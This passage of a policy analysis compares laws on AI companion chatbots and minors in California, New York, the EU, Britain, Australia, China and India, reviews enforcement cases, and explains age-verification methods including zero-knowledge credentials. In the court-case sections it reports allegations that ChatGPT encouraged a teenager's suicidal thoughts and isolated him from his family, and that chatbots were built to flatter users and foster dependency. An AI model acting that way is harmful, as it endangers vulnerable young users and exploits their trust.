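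After a crisis, the law requires an operator that has notified a parent to keep for at least three years any record of a conversation indicating serious self-harm or a risk of it, and not to delete the child's account during that time. The same applies if the operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, and it must then notify a parent if it hasn't already. Connecting a child to the 988 crisis line doesn't seem to count as giving notice. If courts read the law that way, companies that don't want to keep such records will have a reason to connect children to the crisis line instead of notifying a parent.

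Persistent memory is off by default, and only a parent can turn it on. The definition of memory excludes information "necessary to ensure the child's safety", so an operator may still use what a child disclosed last week to protect her. Operators may store conversations for users aged 16 and 17 to reopen, but may not use them to build durable profiles. They can't sell children's data and can use it only to provide the service, protect users or comply with the law.

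Independent audits start in 2029, although companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Auditors must examine both the crisis protocol and the limits on data use, which would help reveal whether a company is using safety data for other purposes. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes SB 243's three duties towards known minors, but most of the replacement duties don't start until 1 July. During those six months, neither law will require break reminders for children, but the duty to refer users to a crisis service will continue.

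### New York's twelve banned features

New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language, including general chatbots, with exceptions for tools limited to tasks such as customer service. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The law forbids operators to offer minors twelve features that it defines as "unsafe". Six concern simulated friendship. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel; claim a relationship with the user or authority over them; present personal opinions or emotional appeals; or flatter the user. It also may not ask unprompted questions about emotions or use personal matters it learned more than twelve hours ago. Four more bans cover promoting suicide, self-harm or substance abuse; encouraging secrecy or isolation;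 putting engagement above safety; and sexually explicit material. The last two cover deceiving minors about the chatbot's nature and any other feature simulating companionship that the attorney general adds by regulation.

An operator can offer these features only to users it has found, by a permitted method, not to be minors, so a company that removes all twelve for everyone needs no age check. Operators that do check ages must offer at least two methods, one of which either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They can accept a user's own statement of age only if the user claims to be under 18. They must delete the information collected for the check immediately after each attempt, unless another law requires them to keep it, and can't use it for anything else. The text seems to let them keep the result, "minor" or "adult", since they would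 otherwise have to repeat the check at every visit.

The twelve-hour rule also covers information from any earlier session. At the signing, Hochul said that chatbots would no longer be able "to keep sensitive information about a minor's physical and mental health", according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The law's wording is narrower. It bans using the information in an interaction but doesn't mention storing it. Unlike California's law, though, it has no exception for safety. If Leila told her companion three weeks ago about cutting herself, it couldn't take that into account tonight. A provider might argue that a separate safety classifier isn't a feature of the companion and so falls outside the ban, but the text doesn't settle this.

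The ban on unprompted emotional questions may also prevent a companion from asking about suicide. Suicide prevention organisations generally advise asking directly whether someone is thinking of it. If Leila writes that she won't need her headphones, asking her that might go "beyond a direct response" to her message. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, told LaCasse that it is "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general could resolve this by regulation.

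New York's duty to notice danger comes from Article 47 of the General Business Law, an earlier statute that the new one leaves in place. Since 5 November 2025, companions have had to detect signs of suicidal ideation or self-harm and direct users to crisis services, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. The statute concerns what a user expresses to the companion, so it does not call for a search for indirect clues. Operators must work out for themselves how to detect such expressions, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. They risk penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

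### What the EU has proposed

The EU KIDS Act is a proposal, so no provider has to comply with it yet. Negreiro and Anaç explain that the EU has no specific framework for AI companions.

According to Roeingh, Article 14 of the proposal would require providers to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duty would cover general chatbots too. Social networks, video platforms and games that include a companion or general chatbot couldn't activate it automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

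Roeingh illustrates how dependency can develop by imagining a companion that remembers a child was lonely, says it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message needs to look harmful. The proposal would require providers to assess risks before release and continue monitoring afterwards, but would exempt micro and small enterprises from the monitoring.

A provider could monitor its product without monitoring each child who uses it, by running test accounts for several weeks or studying volunteers. The phrase "likely to create" supports reading the requirement this way because it describes the product's design. If regulators expected a provider to identify children who are already dependent, the provider would have to profile children over time.

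Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that, under the proposal, children would have to be 15 to open their own accounts on social networks and video-sharing platforms. The proposal sets no comparable minimum age for chatbots, although the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors* records an earlier call for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, unless parents agree. Article 14 applies to systems "accessible to minors", so a provider could probably comply by changing the design for everyone.

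When providers check age, the proposal calls for privacy-preserving methods. LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* lists the EU's own age verification tool as one option. Agustín Reyna of the European Consumer Organisation warned that age verification "would raise serious privacy and data protection concerns of its own". The main limit on data use is the ban on reusing earlier conversations by default, except for safety. Fines could reach 6% of a company's global annual revenue.

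Some evidence supports regulating design instead of relying on parents. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 970 French children and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents. Of the children that age who used it, 14% said they confided in it. Parents who don't know that their child uses a chatbot are unlikely to link their account to the child's, and without that link a parental alert like California's would never reach them.

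### Britain, Australia and China

Britain's plans focus more on restricting access to intimate features than on detecting danger. According to the law firm CMS, the government wants chatbots to use effective age assurance to keep under-18s away from features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction". Teenagers could still use mainstream chatbots. The government would also restrict "similar intimate functionalities" on chatbots more widely. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality a Phrase Defining the Next Year of AI Regulation* interprets this phrase as covering the large general-purpose systems. As of July 2026, the government had not announced its wider measures for chatbots.

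Australia's eSafety Commissioner registered binding industry codes in September 2025, and they have applied to companion chatbots since March 2026. The codes require age checks to keep children from sexually explicit conversations, and they also restrict material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. A provider therefore has to check its users' ages and its chatbot's output, but doesn't have to track a child's moods.

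China comes closest to requiring providers to observe users. Its internet regulator published draft measures on human-like AI services in December 2025, and the final measures took effect in July 2026. The draft would have required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene in extreme cases. It also called for a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly threatened suicide, and for the provider to notify a guardian or emergency contact. Providers can detect an explicit threat by checking individual messages, but they have to observe a user over time to assess dependence.

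### How much observation each duty needs

| Duty | Where | Least observation that could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off by default | California; EU proposal | None |
| Daily time limit | California | A timer on the account, reset each day |
| No simulated romance or claims to be human | California; New York | An output check |
| Extra protection for minors | California; New York | None if everyone gets it; otherwise an age check |
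| Crisis referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts | California; New York | A message check |
| Action on a credible, imminent threat | California | A message check, or a conversation check if the message is ambiguous |
| Avoiding designs likely to create dependency | EU proposal | Tests of the product, on the narrower reading |
| Assessing a user's dependence | China's 2025 draft | A history check |

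Only the Chinese draft clearly calls for a history check. California's time limit involves some tracking, but only of how long a child has been chatting.

A provider that meets its duty by observing as little as possible may still get poor results. Checking a single message won't always show whether it describes a plan or quotes a song lyric, and California requires action only if the threat is credible. The rest of the conversation may show which it is.

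### A 15-year-old with a plan for tonight

Suppose it is August 2027, when California's new duties and India's ban will both be in force. Leila, now 15, tells her companion that she is going to kill herself tonight and that she has everything ready.

In California, the provider must refer her to a crisis service. Her message is explicit enough for the provider to find a credible and imminent threat, so it must also alert a linked parent or connect her directly to 988. The law doesn't require it to call an ambulance. If it alerts her mother, it must keep the record for three years.

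No Indian statute specifically requires companion providers to act, but the provider may give her a crisis line number. The exemption for harmful content supports checking her message so that the reply doesn't make things worse. Telling her mother is probably lawful too, because acting on one explicit message doesn't require monitoring and the Act's emergency provision removes the need for consent. The provider could also use her location to direct an ambulance, but it couldn't safely search the past month's conversations to judge whether she meant it.

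In the EU, the provider can also show her a crisis line. It may be able to rely on the vital interests ground to alert an ambulance crew or a parent, if it can show that she is incapable of consenting. An automatic alert could fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, so it would be legally safer for an employee to read the message first, though help might then come too late. No EU statute specifically requires a companion provider to send an alert, but national law may oblige the employee to act. In France, it is a crime to fail to help a person in danger when one could do it without risk.

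All three legal systems therefore allow the most urgent response. They differ more on what the provider may look at before responding and what it must keep afterwards.

### Which conflicts are real?

California's crisis duty and India's monitoring ban are largely compatible, because a provider can respond to an explicit message without monitoring anyone over time. In California, turning memory off doesn't have to prevent safety checks, and the EU proposal has a similar exception. New York's duties to check age and to delete age data are also compatible if the provider can keep the result of the check.

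Most of these laws apply according to where the user is, so different countries' laws conflict less often than they seem to. A provider can give a child in California different settings from a child in Delhi. But the GDPR also covers companies established in the EU, even when their users live elsewhere. A French company that alerted a Californian parent would have to keep the child's conversation for three years, and a duty under American law doesn't count under the GDPR as a legal obligation that justifies processing. The company would need another ground, such as the defence of legal claims. That might work, but the company would still be storing a detailed record of a child in crisis for years.

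New York's twelve-hour rule creates a more serious problem. A provider can obey both statutes, because checking individual messages satisfies Article 47. But if it wants to exceed the minimum by connecting tonight's remark with last month's, the newer statute may prohibit that. India's ban almost certainly would. California would allow the connection for safety but doesn't require it, so a provider there could ignore the headphones and still comply.

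China's draft rules and India's ban on tracking children are the hardest to reconcile. China's draft would have required providers to assess how dependent a user had become, which involves tracking that India forbids. Under those rules, a company couldn't offer minors the same service in both countries.

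## What have regulators and courts acted against so far?

The main cases against companion providers concern four faults: not checking users' ages, using their data without a lawful basis, failing to act on a known risk, and designing a chatbot in a harmful way. Italy's fine against the companion app Replika is the clearest official finding. A court annulled Italy's larger fine against OpenAI, the best-known American case over a child's death ended in a settlement, and most of the lawsuits against OpenAI are at an early stage. No company has been punished in these cases for checking a child's messages for signs of danger.

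### Replika: no age check and no legal basis

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika to suspend its service in Italy, citing risks to children. The app's American maker, Luka, said minors weren't among its intended users, but it didn't check anyone's age at registration or later. Luka also hadn't identified a legal basis for processing users' data until the day of the order, according to datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros*.

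The Garante fined Luka €5 million in 2025. According to the EDPB, Luka breached several GDPR requirements, including the rules on lawfulness, transparency and data minimisation, and the duty to build data protection into a product's design. That design duty matters for age checks because no GDPR article requires every service to verify ages. The Garante treated the missing check as a flaw in how Luka had designed its data processing.

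After the 2023 order, Replika started asking for a date of birth. The lawyers Hardy and Allnutt (2023) tried the check and reported in *AI Friends or Foes* that the app turned away a user who entered a date of birth that made them under 18, but then returned to the same page, where the user could enter an earlier date and get in. The Garante's technical assessment found that Replika's age check still had several deficiencies by the time of the fine.

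The two faults are connected because a company that relies on users' consent can't tell when it needs a parent's agreement unless it knows which users are children.

The Garante also reserved the right to examine separately whether Luka had a legal basis at each stage of its AI system's life. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that this investigation would focus especially on how Luka trained its language model. A provider that wanted to train a suicide-risk classifier on old conversations would face a similar question, even though the classifier's purpose would be safety.

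### OpenAI's annulled fine

The Garante also temporarily blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. One reason was that ChatGPT had no suitable age check, which the Garante said exposed children to unsuitable answers. It lifted the block on 28 April after OpenAI responded to its concerns, but continued to investigate.

In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that the Garante found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. The other alleged breaches included failing to set up age verification and to notify the authority of a data breach, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*.

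The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) recounts, and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court ruled on only the first of OpenAI's ten objections. It held that Italy had no authority to judge OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The GDPR normally gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment. OpenAI had no such establishment when the Garante blocked ChatGPT, but it set one up in Ireland before the fine.

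The judgment therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have checked ages or had a legal basis for its training data. It also means that the Garante may find it easier to fine a small foreign companion app than ChatGPT, because each national authority can act on its own territory against a company that has no establishment in the EU.

### Why Europe has few penalties

European regulators often leave age rules unenforced. *Mind the Gap* (2025), by the European think tank Interface, tested eight platforms popular with minors, including TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox, and found that all of them relied on users to state their own age when opening an account. Interface blames a failure to enforce existing law more than a lack of law. None of the eight is a dedicated companion service, but *EU lawmakers raise pressure to crack down on AI-fueled online harm* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that European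 lawmakers made a similar complaint about companions in January 2026.

Regulators can also change a product without fining the company. In October 2023 Britain's Information Commissioner provisionally found that Snap hadn't properly assessed the risks that its My AI chatbot posed to children's privacy. Snap then carried out a fuller assessment, and the Commissioner closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty.

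### Garcia: a chatbot's design as a product defect

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that his breakdown was closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with one of the service's characters. Garcia alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem like real people and had offered them to children without adequate safeguards. She relied mainly on product liability, negligence and consumer protection law.

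Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's output. In May 2025 the judge rejected that argument at this early stage and let most of the claims proceed, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product in claims about its defects, but not in claims about the ideas its characters expressed. A family can use this reasoning to challenge a missing age check, or a character that insists it is human, without asking a court to outlaw particular opinions.

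In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle several cases, including Garcia's. They didn't disclose the terms. No jury decided whether the design had caused Sewell's death, and other courts don't have to follow the judge's preliminary ruling.

### Raine: what OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August on grounds including product liability and negligence. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and isolated him from his family.

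Unlike Garcia's, their complaint includes detailed figures about detection. It alleges that OpenAI's moderation system, which scores content for signs of danger, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, allegedly with more than 50% confidence for 181 of them and more than 90% for 23. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory had also recorded that he was 16, according to the complaint. Yet his parents say no safety mechanism ended the conversations or notified them.

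If these allegations are true, OpenAI mainly failed to act on what it had detected. The complaint also describes one failure of detection, in which the system scored the last picture Adam sent at 0% for self-harm. But a check of his messages had already raised hundreds of alarms, some with high confidence, so OpenAI didn't need to build a psychological profile of Adam to find out he was in danger.

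OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said in its court filing that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he started using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

Both accounts could be accurate. A system can flag a message and respond by suggesting a crisis line, then do the same the next night. Over 100 referrals might meet the referral duty in California's SB 243, which came into force after Adam's death, but a jury in a negligence case could still ask whether a reasonable company would have tried something else after the first 20 made no difference. To know it had made 20, a company would need to keep some record across conversations, even if only a count.

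Both sides' figures come from one account whose owner died, so they don't show how accurate the moderation system was in general. Alerting parents after every flag could still produce mostly false alarms. This uncertainty is a reason to test which combinations of flags deserve a response, but a weak reason to do nothing when flags become more frequent every month.

California's courts are handling the Raines' case together with other suits over ChatGPT (Tech Justice Law, *Case Update*). A judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026 (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The group of cases is still growing, and in October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

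### What the states allege

Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main claim, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI falsely told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and didn't take suitable steps to find out which users were children. Finally, they argue that OpenAI designed some models to flatter users and imitate human emotion so that users would become dependent on them.

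Florida had sued in June on similar grounds and has asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors at all, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. A proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data was filed in federal court on behalf of two children the day before the eight states sued.

Oregon followed with a suit against OpenAI on 17 November, seeking at least $2.035 billion. OpenAI allows users aged 13 to 17 if a parent consents, but Oregon alleges that it often fails to confirm this consent. The state also says that ChatGPT for Teens, a newer version that links a parent's account to the child's, didn't alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). After the earlier state suits, OpenAI said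 that it would continue to work with experts and build further safeguards, and pointed to its existing parental controls.

Oregon's claim about the alerts rests on a general consumer protection statute, not on a law that requires alerts. Oregon alleges that OpenAI misrepresented how safe its product was. A company could respond by making its alerts work, or it could reduce its legal risk by promising parents less. If Oregon wins on this point, the court may have to decide whether asking about an eating disorder, which many healthy teenagers do for homework, should be enough to trigger an alert.

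The states allege that OpenAI collected too much data about children but knew too little about which users were children and which of those children were in danger. Both allegations can be true, since a company can hold years of chat logs without using them to protect anyone. But they leave open how much data a careful company should collect.

### The FTC has asked questions so far

The FTC, which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into AI companions on 11 September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information. It asked how they test for and monitor harm to children, enforce age limits, handle personal information from conversations, and make money from users' engagement.

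The FTC issued its orders under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It can use what it learns to open a case, but the orders carried no penalty and didn't require any company to change its product. The FTC had gone further against Snap in January 2025, when it referred a complaint to the Department of Justice over My AI's alleged harms to young users.

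In 2026 the FTC began a separate investigation of AI companies. It has since demanded information from two of them, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports that when the agency confirmed the investigation in September, news reports didn't describe the specific conduct it was examining. It is unclear whether the investigation covers children's use of companions.

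### Character.AI's archive goes up for sale

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale, including its users' conversations. The archive covered more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). A coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the sale.

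*Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the buyer would receive users' conversations along with the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged in its own safety work. Some users had discussed self-harm and suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists. One such character told testers that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me", according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026).

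The states said the proposed deal didn't oblige the buyer to follow the company's privacy policy or honour users' requests to delete their data, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Oregon had already secured a court-appointed monitor to review the proposed sale, according to the department's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026).

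The terms changed on 2 December, when the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, with an offer of more than $32 million. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no accounts or data of under-18 users would go to the buyer. It denies that it is selling data to a data buyer, saying that the new owner will continue to run the service. The court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

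Excluding minors' accounts protects only the minors whom Character.AI can identify. If Leila had said she was 19 when she signed up, her conversations and any risk score could pass to the buyer with the adults' data. The weaker the company's age checks, the more children this exclusion will miss.

The states have also warned that a new owner could undo existing protections. Character.AI had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, and a purchaser could reverse the change, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A new owner could also drop a promise to use safety records only for safety, unless a law or court order binds that owner too.

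### The cases by fault

| Fault | Official finding that led to a penalty | Alleged or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Not checking age | Replika | OpenAI in Italy, where the court annulled the fine without deciding this point; the state suits against OpenAI |
| No lawful basis for data | Replika | OpenAI in Italy, for the same reason; the class action and state suits against OpenAI |
| Failing to act on known risk | None of these cases | Raine; possibly Oregon's claim about missing parental alerts |
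| Harmful design | None of these cases | Garcia, settled before trial; Raine; the state suits against OpenAI |

Only the first two faults have led to a penalty that still appears to stand, partly because a data protection authority can fine a company for having no age check without showing that any particular child was harmed. The Raines, by contrast, have to prove that OpenAI's conduct contributed to their son's death, and OpenAI can argue that he was already at risk.

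### Has any company been punished for monitoring a child for safety?

None of these cases punishes a company for monitoring minors to protect them. The Replika decision comes closest, but only indirectly, because a company with no legal basis for processing its users' data also has none for running safety checks on that data. In the Character.AI bankruptcy, Constantin reports that the states object to selling the risk scores, whether or not the company was right to create them.

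For an American provider, ignoring a clear warning currently seems riskier than checking messages for one. The Raines' lawsuit may encourage companies to respond more, but also to record less, because a record of warnings a company ignored is strong evidence against it. In California, SB 243's referral duty limits how far companies can reduce what they record.

The lack of penalties doesn't mean safety monitoring is lawful elsewhere. India's ban isn't in force yet, and European regulators haven't enforced even simple age rules. Harm from monitoring is also less likely to lead to a case. A family that loses a child may read the chat history and sue, but a teenager whom a classifier wrongly labels as suicidal may never learn of the label, and so never complain.

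## How can a user prove their age without revealing who they are?

To apply rules for children, a chatbot provider often needs to know only whether a user is over 18. Most age checks reveal more, such as the user's name, birth date or appearance. A digital credential can reveal only whether the user is over 18, although someone still has to check an identity document first. The European Union is preparing to offer such a credential across its member states.

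None of the methods in this table involves studying what users write or do. (Inferring age from conversations raises separate problems.)

| Method | Who learns what | What is stored | Who has trouble using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The provider learns whatever age the user types | The typed answer | Almost nobody |
| Identity document | The provider or its contractor learns the name, birth date and document number, and sees the photo | Ideally only the result, but sometimes the images | People without documents, including many teenagers |
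| Facial age estimation | The provider or its contractor sees the face, unless the software runs on the user's device | Ideally only the result | Adults who look young, and people without a camera |
| Age signal | The operating system or app store company learns the age; the provider learns an age bracket | The age, in the device or store account | People who share a device or use a web browser |
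| Reusable credential | An issuer learns the user's identity once; the provider learns yes or no | The credential on the phone, and the result with the provider | People without documents or a supported phone |

### Typed birth dates and uploaded documents

Self-declaration is the most private method and the easiest to defeat. In 2022 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reported that about a third of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had an adult age on it. Parental consent doesn't reliably prevent this. Interface tested the consent tools on YouTube and Fortnite and found that children could easily bypass them or encountered them only after opening an account.

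A document check is much harder to defeat. The user photographs a passport or identity card, and software reads the birth date and looks for signs of forgery. Because a child could borrow a parent's card, many services also ask for a selfie and compare it with the photo on the document. The comparison makes the check more reliable, but the company then handles the user's face and legal identity together. There are few good public figures on how often children still get through.

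Photos of identity documents can leak. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that someone had broken into a customer service contractor's systems and might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government identity documents. The contractor used the photos to review users' appeals of decisions about their age. A company that promises to delete documents after its ordinary age check can therefore still have copies from appeals in its support system.

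Some age-check companies also plan to keep more data than they need. The Australian government says the age assurance trial it funded assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors. Biometric Update reported from the preliminary findings that some of these vendors were building tools that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age. These tools only work if the vendor keeps records that the check itself doesn't require.

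### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation doesn't require a name. The user takes a selfie, and a model trained on faces of known age estimates how old the person is. The provider compares the estimate with a threshold, and the software should then delete the picture. Face recognition, by contrast, compares a face with stored pictures to find out whose it is.

Facial age estimates are too rough to separate a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the algorithms on millions of government photographs. The August 2025 update of its *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) compared 33 algorithms. On good-quality immigration photographs of people aged 18 to 24, the best algorithm was wrong by 2.2 years on average and the worst by 5.9. The algorithms made more errors on lower-quality photos,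 which may well include selfies taken in a dark bedroom.

In the Australian trial, systems accepted many underage users when the threshold was set at the legal age itself. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) tested systems mostly on school students. With a minimum age of 16, systems from six providers wrongly accepted 73% of 15-year-olds and 59% of 14-year-olds. They also rejected 14% of 16-year-olds according to the report's table, or 8.5% according to its text. These figures leave out two other providers whose systems did consistently badly. With a minimum age of 13, which the most popular chatbots use, systems from seven providers accepted 63% of 12-year-olds and 45% of 10-year-olds.

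### What a buffer age costs

The usual remedy is to add a buffer above the minimum age. A service with a minimum age of 18 might accept only people who look at least 25 and send everyone else to a second check, such as a document check. A higher threshold stops more minors but sends more adults to the second check.

Suppose that 1,000 17-year-olds and 10,000 adults try to use the adult version of an AI companion, and the provider uses Regula's age-estimation algorithm, one of the most accurate in NIST's August 2025 results. With an age threshold of 25, the provider would admit 24 of the minors (2.4%) and require a second check for 1,260 of the adults (12.6%). With a threshold of 28, it would admit 5 minors (0.5%) and require a second check for 1,900 adults (19%). The higher threshold would therefore stop 19 more minors and require a second check for 640 more adults, or about 34 adults for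 each minor.

This example understates the burden on young adults because NIST's figure for adults gives equal weight to every age from 18 to 71. At a threshold of 25, the same algorithm would refer 96% of 18-year-olds and 88% of 20-year-olds to a document check. If a companion's adult users are mostly in their late teens and early twenties, few of them will avoid that check through facial estimation.

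The choice of algorithm matters as much as the threshold. With a threshold of 25, the share of 17-year-olds accepted ranged from 1.9% for the best algorithm to 52% for the worst. Younger teenagers are easier to recognise, and the best algorithms accepted only about one in a thousand 14-year-olds. The Australian trial suggested that wrongful acceptances at an 18+ gate approach zero when the threshold is around 21 or 22, but at a threshold of 22, NIST's weighted measure of how many minors get through ranged from 1.5% to 50%.

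Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports newer results from May 2026, in which the lowest rate of wrongful acceptance at an age threshold of 25 was 1.7%. Several algorithms had already scored below 1% on NIST's weighted measure in 2025, so the two figures probably don't measure the same thing. Average errors and gaps between demographic groups were also shrinking among the newest algorithms.

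All these figures come from cooperative subjects. NIST's tests exclude disguises, cosmetics and other attempts to fool the camera, so they don't measure how often a determined teenager would succeed. Estimates for the same person also vary from moment to moment. When NIST's researchers ran the algorithms on a one-minute phone video of a team member, the estimated age changed as he talked, smiled and took off his glasses. A service that allows unlimited attempts will therefore accept more minors than the single-photo figures suggest.

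### Whose age the software gets wrong

Most algorithms in NIST's tests wrongly accepted girls more often than boys. NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and doesn't classify people by skin tone. With Regula's algorithm and a threshold of 25, about 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa passed as adults, compared with 0.3% of boys born there and none of the boys born in Eastern Europe. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025), an earlier summary of the tests, reports average errors ranging from 1.8 years for East European men to 3.3 years for East African women. A provider that chooses its buffer from an overall average would leave some groups of girls less protected than it thinks.

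The Australian trial measured skin tone on a six-point scale from dermatology. The average error was 2.55 years for the two lightest types and 3.01 years for the two darkest, about 18% larger. The Age Check Certification Scheme judged the gap acceptable because no group's error was far enough from the average to break a rule of thumb borrowed from American employment law. But an average error doesn't show how many people are wrongly placed above or below an age threshold. The scheme also reported more false acceptances among users with darker skin, and said its samples of First Nations Australians were too small to determine how well the systems work for them.

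### Age signals from a phone or app store

With an age signal, the user or a parent enters an age once, when setting up a device or account. Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, each app that requests the signal receives one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. If Leila's mother set up Leila's phone correctly, the companion's provider would learn that Leila is between 13 and 15 without learning her birthday or seeing her face.

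An age signal can be wrong because the California law requires whoever sets up the account to state an age but not to prove it. The signal should still be more reliable than a birth date typed into each app, since a parent who sets up a young child's device has little reason to lie and the child can't easily give each chatbot a different age. It works badly on a family tablet registered to an adult, and a signal sent to apps doesn't help when a child opens the chatbot in a browser.

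Signals also give more responsibility to a few large companies. Interface reports that Meta and Aylo, which runs Pornhub, want the operating system or app store to check ages, while Apple and Google resist this. Each side would prefer the other to bear the cost and take the blame for mistakes.

### How a credential proves "over 18" and nothing else

A reusable credential is as reliable as a document check and more private than a selfie. Suppose Leila's 19-year-old cousin wants to use the adult version of an AI companion.

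1. She scans her passport or identity card with an app on her phone. An issuer, such as a government agency, checks that the document is genuine and belongs to her.
2. The issuer writes a short statement, "the holder is over 18", signs it digitally and sends it to her phone. Only the issuer can create the signature, because it requires a secret key. Anyone can check it with a matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the statement.
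3. When she opens the companion, its provider asks her phone to prove that she is over 18. The request includes a new random number, so that nobody can reuse an old proof.
4. She approves the request, and her phone computes the proof.
5. The provider checks the proof with the issuer's public key and records that she is an adult.

The issuer takes no part in the last three steps, so it doesn't need to know which chatbot she uses. The provider never receives her document.

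In the simplest version of step 4, the phone would send the signed statement itself. The statement contains no name, but its signature is a long number unique to that statement. If the issuer kept a copy with her name and the provider kept one with her conversations, anyone who obtained both records could match them and link her legal name to her most private conversations.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without giving them any other information. A standard illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a friend who can't tell those colours apart. To convince him that the balls differ, you let him hide them behind his back, swap them or not, and show them again. You then tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would guess right only half the time, and the chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.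 After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

The cousin's phone does something similar in a single computation. Call the statement *m*, the signature *s* and the issuer's public key *K*. The phone proves that it holds some *m* and *s* such that

*m* says "over 18", and Verify(*K*, *m*, *s*) = true

without sending *m* or *s*. The phone adds new random numbers each time, so two proofs from the same credential have nothing in common that would link them. The provider still sees *K*, which may tell it which country's issuer signed the statement.

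Without a zero-knowledge proof, the issuer can supply a batch of signed statements, each for a single use. Two chatbot companies can't match their records, because they never see the same signature. But the issuer made all the signatures, so if it kept copies, it could still match its records with either company's.

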